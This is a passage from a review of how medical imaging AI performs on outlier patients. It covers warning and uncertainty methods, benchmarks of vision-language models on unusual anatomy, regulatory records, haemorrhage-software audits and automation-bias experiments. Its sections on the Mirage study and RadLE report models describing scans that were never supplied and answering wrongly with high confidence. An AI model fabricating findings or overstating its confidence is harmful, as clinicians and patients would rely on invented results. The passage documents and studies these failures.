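The experiments above mostly asked whether a method could recognise an unfamiliar scan. Zenk and colleagues asked whether it could recognise a bad outline. They compared methods on five public collections of three-dimensional scans and a simplified two-dimensional set of brain scans:

| Collection | How the test scans differed from the training scans |
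|---|---|
| Brain tumours, two-dimensional | Artificial image faults |
| Brain tumours | A larger share of low-grade tumours |
| Heart | Other makes of scanner |
| Prostate | Other institutions |
| COVID-19 lung damage | Other institutions |
| Kidney tumours | No deliberate difference |

The researchers trained 25 networks for each collection of scans, using five random starting values for each of five ways of dividing the training data. On ordinary test scans, the median Dice score was usually around 0.9. It generally fell on the shifted scans, though the networks outlined some of those well. The networks also failed on several ordinary scans, especially of kidney tumours and COVID-19.

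A warning can therefore correctly identify a scan as unfamiliar even when the model's outline is accurate. A likely example is the patient who had lost half the liver, in whom the liver model correctly left out the gallbladder. Flagging that patient would have been reasonable, but a reviewer would have had no gallbladder error to correct.

To score the methods, the researchers defined the risk of an outline as 1 minus its Dice score, then calculated two quantities at every possible threshold:

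coverage = accepted scans ÷ all scans

selective risk = total risk of the accepted scans ÷ number of accepted scans

One example has four scans with risks of 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72. A perfect method would rank them in that order, from most to least confident. The table shows the selective risk for this order and for two orders with one mistake each.

| Coverage | Perfect order | Best two scans swapped | Worst two scans swapped |
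|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 75% | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.440 |
| 50% | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 25% | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

Many earlier studies used a rank correlation, which penalises the two swaps equally. Selective risk shows that the first swap is much more serious, because it ranks an outline with a Dice score of 0.50 ahead of one with 0.90. The researchers summarised each method by its average selective risk over all thresholds.

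Pairwise Dice within an ensemble of five networks was the best method overall, and pairwise Dice with Monte Carlo dropout was a close second. On the kidney and COVID-19 scans, the ensemble's average selective risk could be more than 0.1 lower than that of a single network with averaged voxel uncertainty, meaning that the Dice scores of its accepted outlines were more than 0.1 higher on average. This advantage came partly from better outlines and partly from better warnings. The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers measured risk by the distance between edges instead of by Dice.

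The Mahalanobis distance was not among the best methods on this task, but it came first on most of the collections when the researchers used it to pick out the shifted scans instead. Its weaker result here is compatible with its success in the COVID-19 study by González and colleagues, because the two tests measured different things.

Ensembles can still fail without warning. In one kidney example from Zenk and colleagues, the networks marked masses outside the kidneys and an additional kidney, but their outputs were too similar to trigger a warning. Networks trained on the same scans can all learn the same wrong rule. Disagreement between networks would probably still expose some false organs, such as the false gallbladders in the UK Biobank, because their number varied between versions of the same network.

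This benchmark did not select outlier patients either. The random sample of 122 kidney patients may have included a few, but there are no separate results for them.

### False alarms when outliers are rare

A warning method with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because ordinary scans far outnumber outliers. Suppose 1% of a hospital's scans are outliers, and the method flags 95% of the outliers and 5% of the ordinary scans. Out of 10,000 scans, it would flag 95 of the 100 outliers and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary scans. Only 95 of the 590 flagged scans, or 16%, would be outliers.

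In general, if p is the share of outliers, s the share of them that the method flags, and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flagged scans that show outliers = (s × p) ÷ [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

| Outliers among all patients | False-alarm rate | Flagged scans per 10,000 | Share that show outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 1,382 | 7% |
| 1% | 5% | 590 | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 194 | 49% |
| 10% | 5% | 1,400 | 68% |

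All four rows assume that the method flags 95% of outliers. The first row uses roughly the false-alarm rate from the COVID-19 study, and the last might apply to a clinic that sees many patients after surgery.

The share of flagged scans with a serious error may be lower or higher than these figures. If the segmentation model outlines half of the outliers correctly, only about 8% of the 590 flagged scans in the second row are failures on outlier patients. But some flagged scans of ordinary patients may also have bad outlines, which would be useful to correct.

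Woodland and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms could lead clinicians to distrust the warnings. They also warn that a clinician might assume an outline is correct because the program did not flag it. In the 1% example, only five of the 9,410 unflagged scans would show an outlier. That figure depends on the method catching 95% of outliers, which none of these experiments has shown for patients with missing organs or very large tumours.

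### The cost of abstention

A system abstains when the hospital withholds the model's output for flagged scans. In the example with 590 flagged scans out of 10,000, coverage (the share of scans for which the output is released) is 94%. If outlining a scan by hand takes 20 minutes, staff would spend about 197 hours on the flagged scans, compared with 3,333 hours for all 10,000. With one network design, the Mahalanobis distance flagged three quarters of ordinary scans, which would leave staff with most of the outlining.

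Overall coverage can hide differences between patients, just as an average Dice score can. In the same example, the system provides outlines for 95% of ordinary patients but only 5% of outliers. Withholding an outline is safer than providing a wrong one, but the outliers get almost no benefit from the software and may wait longer for a person to outline their scans. A hospital should report coverage separately for each kind of patient.

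The hospital also has to decide how much risk to accept. Zenk and colleagues give the example of requiring the accepted outlines to have an average Dice score above 0.9. That rule alone would not protect outlier patients, because a few failures barely change an average. A limit on the number of harmful failures would be more useful, with harm defined in advance, as in the kidney test plan.

Zenk and colleagues concentrate on accepting or rejecting complete outputs, but they note that part of an output could be accepted for some uses. For the woman with one kidney, the software could release the outlines of her liver and spleen and flag only the left kidney for a clinician to check. This would require a confidence score for each organ, which some of the methods they tested could not provide without changes.

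## Tests of general-purpose models on difficult cases

The models in the earlier tests each do one job and learned mostly from medical images. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini learn from enormous collections of text and pictures, many of them from the internet. A model that takes both pictures and text is called a vision-language model.

A general-purpose model might cope better with outlier patients for two reasons. Its training data probably includes a wider range of unusual anatomy, including textbook pictures of rare conditions. It can also use a written surgical history, so a doctor could type that the patient's left kidney has been removed. But unusual bodies are rare even in a huge dataset, and most text about kidneys describes people with two, so a model could learn to answer "two" without counting the kidneys in the image.

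### Unusual anatomy

In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models and three medical students the same questions about 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. They kept the questions simple, such as how many kidneys an image shows, so that a wrong answer would not merely reflect a lack of medical knowledge.

| | Correct, typical anatomy | Correct, unusual anatomy | Gave the usual answer for unusual anatomy |
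|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91% | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 26% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44% | 37% | 41% |
| MedGemma 4B | 70% | 33% | 44% |
| Average of 25 models | 71% | 28% | 59% |

The 25 models averaged about 50% over the typical and unusual anatomy groups. A program that ignored every image and always gave the usual answer would have the same average, scoring about 100% on typical anatomy and 0% on unusual anatomy. The models were not simply giving the usual answer every time, since they also got 29% of the typical images wrong. GPT-5 averaged 62%, and the students averaged 87%.

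When a patient's kidneys had fused into one organ, the models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. Segmentation networks made a similar error on the RAOS scans, where they drew left kidneys that were not there.

MedGemma, a version of Gemma with wider medical training, did far better than Gemma on typical anatomy but no better on unusual anatomy. In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy on unusual anatomy was 25% for the smallest model and 26% for one with over 100 times as many parameters. Giving three leading models more computing time to reason changed their scores on unusual anatomy by 1 to 4 percentage points. When the researchers allowed "Unsure" as an answer, leading models chose it for 2.5% of the unusual images, so this option would have caught few errors.

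A model may fail on an unusual case because it detects the unusual feature but gives it too little weight. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) found signs of this in tests with non-medical pictures, such as one of a rabbit with four ears. Average accuracy across 16 models fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, on which people scored 97.5%. The numbers inside the models still contained some of the evidence needed for the right answer.

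Some medical models seem to use the image more when a case is unusual. A Russian news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), describes an audit in which researchers in Hyderabad compared heat maps of four models' attention on chest X-rays with the areas that radiologists had marked. In typical cases, the maps were no more accurate than a template of where disease usually appears. In atypical cases, the maps from two models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma-4B, followed the individual image. But a well-placed heat map doesn't mean that the model's answer is right.

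Most of the variants that Mayer and colleagues describe, such as extra fingers and mirrored organs, are present from birth, so results could differ for patients who have had major surgery or have very large tumours. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Mayer and colleagues also ran a small test of clinical decisions rather than kidney counting, in which three models chose how to manage a patient. All three did better on unusual anatomy than on typical anatomy. They tended to pick the more cautious option, which was correct for the unusual cases and wrong for the typical ones. Their overall accuracy was close to that of a rule that ignores the image.

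### Surgical history and altered questions

The wording of a prompt can strongly affect a model's output. When Mayer and colleagues added a warning that an image might show rare anatomy, seven of eight models improved by 4 to 14 points on the unusual images, although a large gap remained. When they instead included a false description of what is normal, the models began to fail on typical images.

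A correct surgical history might therefore stop a model from reporting a kidney that has been removed, but an incorrect one could make it overlook a kidney that is plainly visible. HALOS, the gallbladder method, also depends on accurate records, but its developers measured how well it worked with such records. Mayer and colleagues leave the effect of real patient histories to future research.

Tests with written questions suggest that models can also disregard a missing body part when the text says it is missing. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions, many of which combine a familiar pattern with a fact that rules out the familiar answer. One describes a patient who takes blood thinners, a common cause of brain bleeds, but has no brain. GPT-4o still considered a bleed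 inside the skull possible. In a question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 suggested measuring it on the forehead, which is impossible.

Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The models are now old. The physicians' score shows that many of the questions were hard or open to dispute. The researchers also designed the questions to mislead models, so the scores don't measure how often models err on ordinary patients.

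Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, used 5,383 pairs of written cases. Each pair starts with a typical case of one disease. The second case keeps most of the description but changes the key evidence, so that a competing disease becomes the correct diagnosis. Among the pairs where a model gets the first case right, the researchers calculate

bias trap rate = altered cases given the original diagnosis ÷ original cases diagnosed correctly

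For example, a model that diagnosed 80 original cases correctly but repeated the old diagnosis in 40 of the 80 altered ones would have a bias trap rate of 50%. Chen and colleagues tested 17 models and systems built on them, and found that leading models often made this error despite high accuracy on the original cases. GPT-5 completely ignored the key evidence in more than 35% of its errors.

Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% valid, so faulty questions probably explain few of the errors. But the altered cases describe patients with another known disease, many of whom would not be outliers. The test measures whether a model changes its answer when the evidence changes, which is necessary but not sufficient for handling outliers.

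In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 exam questions with "None of the other answers" and left the patient details unchanged. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. All six models did worse, although the two designed to reason step by step lost the least. Part of the drop may come from a tendency to avoid "none" options rather than from weak medical reasoning. The study had no human comparison group.

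### Descriptions of images that don't exist

A model can also describe a scan that nobody gave it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including chest X-rays and brain MRI, and sent them to models without any images. They used another model, GPT-5, to identify "mirages", which they defined as responses that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* reports that the paper appeared as a preprint on 26 March 2026 and had not yet been peer reviewed.

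The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. The models detected missing images more often on chat websites than through the APIs that software developers use, but this difference disappeared when the prompt claimed that there was an attachment.

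Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the model named diseases more often in total, including heart attacks and skin cancer. The prompt may have encouraged these diagnoses, because the researchers told the model that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis.

Across six standard image tests, four models also kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when the images were removed. On one medical test with five options per question, where random guessing would give 20%, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 44% without. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

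A high score on an image test may therefore come partly from clues in the wording and from knowing which diseases are common. Neither helps when a patient's scan differs from what is typical. Suppose the woman without a left kidney has pain on her left side, and her doctor asks a model whether the scan shows a kidney stone there. A model relying on the wording of the question could describe a stone in a kidney she doesn't have, and the description would look as though it were based on her scan.

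That example is an inference, because Asadi and colleagues did not test patients with unusual anatomy. They also do not claim that models ignore the images they receive, and Asadi told Live Science that the models are "very good at interpreting images".

A hospital could check how much the scan affects a model's answers by asking each question with and without the scan, a comparison that Asadi and colleagues recommend. If the model reports two kidneys both times for patients who have only one, the scans are not affecting its answer. The hospital would need to test several patients, because a single matching answer could be a coincidence.

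### Radiology's Last Exam

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests diagnosis on hard cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes the first version as a set of complex cases chosen to separate novices from experts. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) reports scores on its 50 cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5 30%. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% when it came out in November 2025.

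RadLE 2.0 (2026) has 200 cases and also tests whether a model signals when it might be wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each model rates its confidence from 0 to 4 and can answer "I don't know" for zero points. A confident correct answer earns full points, and a confident wrong one loses the same number.

The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case if all cases count equally. If p is the chance that a fully confident answer is right, its expected score is then

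10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20p − 10

The expected score for a fully confident answer is positive only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above 0.5, so a model should not give one if it is more likely to be wrong than right. A model that answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 120 right and 80 wrong would score 400. If it said "I don't know" in 60 of the 80 cases it got wrong, it would score 1,000 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

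Radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the highest-scoring of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, nearly matching the radiologists. Muse Spark 1.1 was best at referring uncertain cases to a human. Models built specifically for medicine answered nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

These results show that the models are quickly becoming more accurate but remain overconfident. They provide little evidence about outlier patients. The Decoder does not report how many cases were rare, subtle or anatomically abnormal, though the CRASH Lab has announced a full paper that may include these figures. In the first version, one case that GPT-5 failed and Gemini 3.0 Pro solved was acute appendicitis, a common disease. A scan can be hard to read because the signs are faint, even if the patient's anatomy is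 ordinary.

Models also struggle with some cases that people find easy. Medical students found most of the unusual anatomy in Mayer and colleagues' test easy to recognise, but the models did not. A test made up of cases that radiologists find hard could therefore leave out the patients on whom models perform worst.

### Undisclosed training data

Testers can call a scan out-of-distribution only if they know what the training data contain, as Weikert and colleagues did for their lung-nodule algorithm. But the companies behind the leading general-purpose models do not publish a list of their training images, so outsiders cannot measure how much a scan differs from those images.

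Mayer and colleagues used public images, some of which may have been in the models' training data, so a wrong answer doesn't show that a scan was out of distribution. If so, the models failed on images they had trained on, and they might do even worse on new patients with the same anatomy. A correct answer is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have learned the answer along with the image. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy even without images, which suggests that the model had learned something about the test.

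Keeping test cases private, as the CRASH Lab did with the first version of RadLE, makes memorised answers less likely. It does not show how different the cases are from the training data, because a private scan of appendicitis may look much like thousands of public ones.

Testers can measure how a patient's anatomy differs from normal, for example by recording tumour diameter or which organs are missing. They could also ask a model the same questions about scans of the same people before and after surgery. If its accuracy was lower on the later scans, a hospital would know that the model was less reliable for such patients, whether or not its training data included similar scans.

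## Products in use: approval files, hospital audits and incident reports

Makers of medical products disclose more about their software than developers of general-purpose models do. In the United States, a product needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale, and the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence. Some hospitals later audit the products they use, and makers and medical staff report malfunctions and injuries to public databases. These records were not designed to track unusual anatomy, so they contain little information about patients with very large tumours or missing organs.

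### Clearance summaries

Most AI products reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. This does not always require new clinical evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, 668 of them through this route. Of these summaries, 53.3% gave no sample size, and the median in the rest was 300 people.

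Only 60 of the 691 summaries (8.7%) reported results separately for different groups of patients. They compared patients by sex (49 devices), age (37), race or ethnicity (17), body mass index (5), diabetes (1) and skin tone (1). Lin and colleagues also looked for groups defined by other factors, but their list doesn't include earlier surgery or tumour size, which suggests that few makers, if any, reported results by either. Comparisons of demographic groups rose from 2.5% of summaries before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards.

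A study of typical size would reveal little about how a product performs on rare anatomy. At the UK Biobank's rate, 300 abdominal scans would include about 11 people without a gallbladder. Even if the product made no errors on those 11, its true failure rate in such patients could be as high as 24%.

Lin and colleagues reproduce short descriptions of the safety testing for two products. The maker of THINQ, which analyses brain scans, compared its output with images labelled by experts and checked that repeat scans gave consistent results. For Hepatic VCAR, GE's liver software, the description lists risk analysis, design reviews and performance testing. Neither description mentions large tumours or previous surgery. The complete files may contain more, but a surgeon could not tell from these excerpts whether THINQ works on a brain with a resection cavity or Hepatic VCAR on a liver with one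 lobe removed.

A later survey, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), found similar gaps among 903 devices listed by August 2024. Makers reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, said they had done none for 218, and did not say either way for 180. Of the 505 studies, 28.7% gave information on men and women separately and 23.2% on age groups.

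Research published outside the approval process usually lacks demographic subgroup results too. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* covers 545 validation studies of radiology products, of which 77 gave both the size of a demographic subgroup and the product's results for it. Prospective trials are even rarer, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports registered trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices.

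A maker may have tested its product on unusual patients without mentioning them in the public summary. The FDA's reviewers see a longer, confidential submission, so the surveys measure only what hospitals can find out before buying a product.

### Brain haemorrhage software after surgery

Hospital audits are more informative because someone has reviewed the individual errors. Several examine software that searches head CT scans for haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) and alerts a radiologist. Missing bone, scar tissue or small amounts of blood from earlier surgery might cause the software to make errors.

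In *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images*, Seyam, Weikert and colleagues (2022) audited Aidoc's intracranial haemorrhage software on 3,017 emergency patients at their university hospital, including those who had had surgery. The software found 87.2% of the haemorrhages and raised 157 false alarms. Defects left by surgery or an earlier stroke caused 37 of the false alarms (24%), and tumours caused 24.

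As in the hip-fracture audit, a group's share of the errors does not show how often the software was wrong about that group. If 300 patients without a haemorrhage had a defect from surgery or stroke, 37 false alarms would be a rate of 12%, about twice the 6.1% for all patients without a haemorrhage. If 1,000 had such a defect, the rate would be 3.7%, and the software would have done better on them than on the other patients without a haemorrhage.

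A second audit of Aidoc's software did compare patients with and without earlier surgery. *Diagnostic accuracy and failure mode analysis of a deep learning algorithm* (Voter, Meram and colleagues, 2021) covers 3,605 consecutive emergency scans from one American institution. The software missed 27 of 349 haemorrhages and raised 74 false alarms. It performed significantly worse in people who had had neurosurgery. *How well can AI software spot intracranial bleeding on head CT?* (Ridley) reports that earlier surgery remained significant in an analysis that also included age and the type and number of haemorrhages. This is the clearest evidence from a product in use that surgery makes errors more likely, but statistical significance does not show how much more likely.

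Two other audits sorted false alarms by cause. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* covers a British company that reads scans remotely for hospitals, and *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* compares software with trainee radiologists on emergency scans.

| Audit | False alarms | Caused by earlier surgery | Caused by tumours or other masses |
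|---|---|---|---|
| Seyam and colleagues | 157 | 37, including old strokes | 24 |
| *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* | 69 | None listed (5 unexplained) | 15 |
| *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* | 101 | Some of a mixed group of 14 | 16 |

Tumours and other masses caused about one in six false alarms across the three audits, usually because they looked as bright as blood. The figures for surgery vary much more. A hospital with a neurosurgery department probably scans more people who have had operations, and the auditors used different categories. Some categories are too broad to separate unusual patients from ordinary ones. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, a British study of chest X-rays, classed 69.9% of 943 false positives as normal or variant anatomy.

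One product did well on patients unlike those in its training data. *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested VeriScout, whose developers had removed all postoperative scans from its training set. Of 527 consecutive scans at a Sydney hospital, 45 showed signs of earlier neurosurgery. The software found all 20 haemorrhages in this group and raised one false alarm in the other 25 patients. With so few patients, the true detection rate could be as low as 84%. Several of the researchers work at the centre that makes the platform VeriScout runs on.

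Blood in an operated head may look enough like it does in other patients for VeriScout to recognise it. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* also describes three products as robust to the effects of surgery, but it bases this on their overall accuracy in ordinary practice, which could hide errors in a small group of patients.

The radiologists' reports can be wrong too. Experts rechecked every scan in the Sydney study and found that some original reports had dismissed small amounts of blood as normal change after recent surgery. Seyam and colleagues treated the radiology report as the correct answer, so if their hospital's radiologists made the same mistake, some of the 37 false alarms were real haemorrhages. A haemorrhage that both the software and the radiologist missed would have counted as a correct result.

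Seyam and colleagues thought most postoperative false alarms were easy to recognise and did not find that the alarms disrupted radiologists' work. But *False Positives in Artificial Intelligence Prioritization Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage Identification* describes two patients with false alarms after surgery, one of whom had further tests to confirm that the software was wrong.

### Recalls and incident reports

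In a recall, a maker withdraws or corrects a product already on sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined whether recalls were linked to a lack of clinical testing. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of the 950 devices in the study had 182 recall events, and that about 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. Lee and colleagues concluded that recalls were uncommon and mostly involved products without clinical validation, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

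A diagnostic error could be a missed tumour in an outlier patient or an unrelated problem. Lin and colleagues list the reasons for recalls of 40 AI devices. One device had low sensitivity and another gave incorrect measurements, but others had a weak battery, a probe handle that might crack, or grease that left marks on head scans.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the 903 devices from Windecker and colleagues' survey. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Many of the tools that outline organs or tumours are software alone. The low recall rate for software-only products offers limited reassurance about these tools, because incident reports do not reliably lead to recalls.

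Ren and colleagues searched for reports on the 903 devices in the FDA's MAUDE database, which takes reports from makers, medical staff and others, and in safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. They found nothing for 826 of the devices, yet makers had recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of the 43 devices recalled in total. The researchers searched by the names of products and makers, so they may have missed some reports, but the lack of a report was still poor evidence that a product had no faults.

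An invented example shows how failures on outliers could go unreported. Suppose hospitals use a kidney tool on 100,000 scans a year, 1% of the scans are of outlier patients, and the tool fails on half of those, or 500 scans. If clinicians notice 400 of the failures, correct the outlines and report 1% of the errors they notice, the database gains four reports. A reader could not work out from those four reports that the tool fails on half of all outliers.

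The reports would probably not identify the patients as outliers either. The codes that Ren and colleagues used classify what went wrong with the device, such as its output, its software or the way staff used it, and do not record whether the patient had one kidney or a 10 cm tumour. A written description would include the patient's surgical history only if the reporter knew about it and thought it relevant. Makers of 552 of the devices could also report some malfunctions in grouped summaries, which leave less room for details about each patient.

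The same problems affect a Reuters investigation of AI in operating rooms, which Tuoi Tre News republished in February 2026 as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts*. It focuses on TruDi, a navigation system for sinus operations. The maker, Acclarent, added AI to the system in 2021. In the three years before the update, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to the extract on The Independent Variable. Since then, the agency has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

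According to Ground News, reports and court documents describe at least ten patients injured between late 2021 and November 2025 in operations that used TruDi, and lawsuits allege that its AI contributed to strokes and surgical errors. Integra LifeSciences responded that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi, and said there is "no credible evidence" linking the AI to injuries. Reuters counted at least 1,401 FDA reports involving AI devices, of which at least 115 (8%) mentioned problems with software or algorithms.

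The increase in reports about TruDi is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the AI caused the injuries. Surgeons may have used the system in more operations after 2021, and publicity can prompt people to report problems. To find out whether outlier patients were at greater risk, investigators would need to know how many of the injured patients had unusual sinuses or earlier sinus surgery, and how common each was among all patients treated with TruDi.

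### FDA and EU requirements

The FDA proposed more detailed expectations in a 67-page draft guidance in January 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The draft covers a product's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. It was still a draft on 2 May 2026, according to Chen (2026), *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*. The FDA's agenda puts the final version on its B-list of lower-priority guidance. Even final guidance of this kind consists of recommendations, and makers can meet the law in other ways.

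A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists documents on performance testing and risk management, measures against bias, and labelling that explains a product's limitations. According to another law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, developers are expected to "validate performance and safety across representative populations" and watch for changes in performance after sale. Representative testing is a sensible way to address the demographic gaps in the clearance summaries, but a representative sample would contain too few outliers to show how a product performs on them.

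A related FDA guidance document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final. It covers plans in which a maker describes future changes to its AI in advance. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. To protect outlier patients, the plan would have to include retesting the AI on their data after each retraining.

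Researchers cannot easily repeat the American surveys in Europe because, as Windecker and colleagues point out, there is no dedicated public list of AI devices with the CE mark, which a product needs for sale in the European Union (EU). Ren and colleagues note that the EU's Medical Device Regulation makes safety notices about corrective actions mandatory, but these notices help only after somebody has discovered a fault. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. Lin and colleagues note that the act includes safety requirements for AI models.

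### Intended use and clinician review

Makers can point out that each product has an intended use, which states the task and the patients it is for, and that a clinician is supposed to check the output. The American Medical Association also holds that AI should not operate without oversight by a health professional, according to Healthcare Brew. Wang and colleagues argue that software for sorting urgent scans carries "minimal if any risk" when it fails, because the patient then gets standard care.

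Makers can also argue that requiring more testing would delay patients' access to software that already helps. If a regulator required 59 patients from each of 20 unusual groups, a maker would need 1,180 scans, many of them from people with rare conditions. In the Sydney study, VeriScout found 92% of haemorrhages, while the original radiology reports identified 88%. In the comparison with trainee radiologists, the software flagged six of the 12 haemorrhages that the trainees had missed.

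The argument about standard care holds for sorting software only if radiologists read unflagged scans as soon as they would have without the software. If flagged scans move to the front of the queue, a patient whose haemorrhage the software missed may wait longer than before. The argument is weaker still for software that measures organs, because a wrong kidney volume can go straight into a report or treatment plan unless somebody notices it. Separate experiments are needed to test whether clinicians notice such errors.

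In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, software approved for adults had a sensitivity of only 67.2% on 2,273 chest X-rays of children. Intended-use limits protect patients from such errors only if hospitals can apply them. A hospital can enforce an age limit automatically because a scan's file normally includes the patient's age. A rule that excludes people who have lost a kidney is much harder to enforce because surgical records can be incomplete.

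Even without testing a product on every possible group of patients, its maker could state on the label how many patients with earlier surgery or very large tumours it had tested the product on, and what the results were. If it had tested none from one of these groups, the hospital would know to test the product on that group first.

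## Experiments on whether clinicians catch the errors

Requiring clinicians to check an AI product's output protects patients only if the clinicians notice its errors. They may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when their own evidence contradicts it. Researchers test for this bias by showing clinicians incorrect AI results and comparing their answers with those they give without AI or with correct AI results.

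### Wrong results on X-rays and mammograms

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half the X-rays showed lung cancer, and the radiologists had to decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In the first session, they worked alone. In the others, they also saw results supposedly from an AI, which the researchers had made up and which were wrong for 12 patients. One radiologist doubted that the results came from an AI, so the researchers analysed only the other five radiologists' readings.

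| Session | Four cancers that the AI called normal: no follow-up requested | Eight patients without cancer that the AI called abnormal: follow-up requested |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result stays on the patient's record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result stays on record, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, and those for missed cancers are based on only 20 decisions per session. Bernstein and colleagues think they probably understated the effect, because they chose cases that the radiologists were likely to get right. That is true of the four cancers, but the radiologists got the other eight cases wrong about half the time even without AI.

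In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI. Some of the gap could therefore be because the 12 mammograms were harder to rate.

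A more recent experiment used real mistakes made by Lunit, a commercial product. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpret 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers that Lunit had failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on the images of these cancers slightly less often with AI. Of the three experiments, this is the closest to a silent failure, because the readers had no warning that the software had missed anything.

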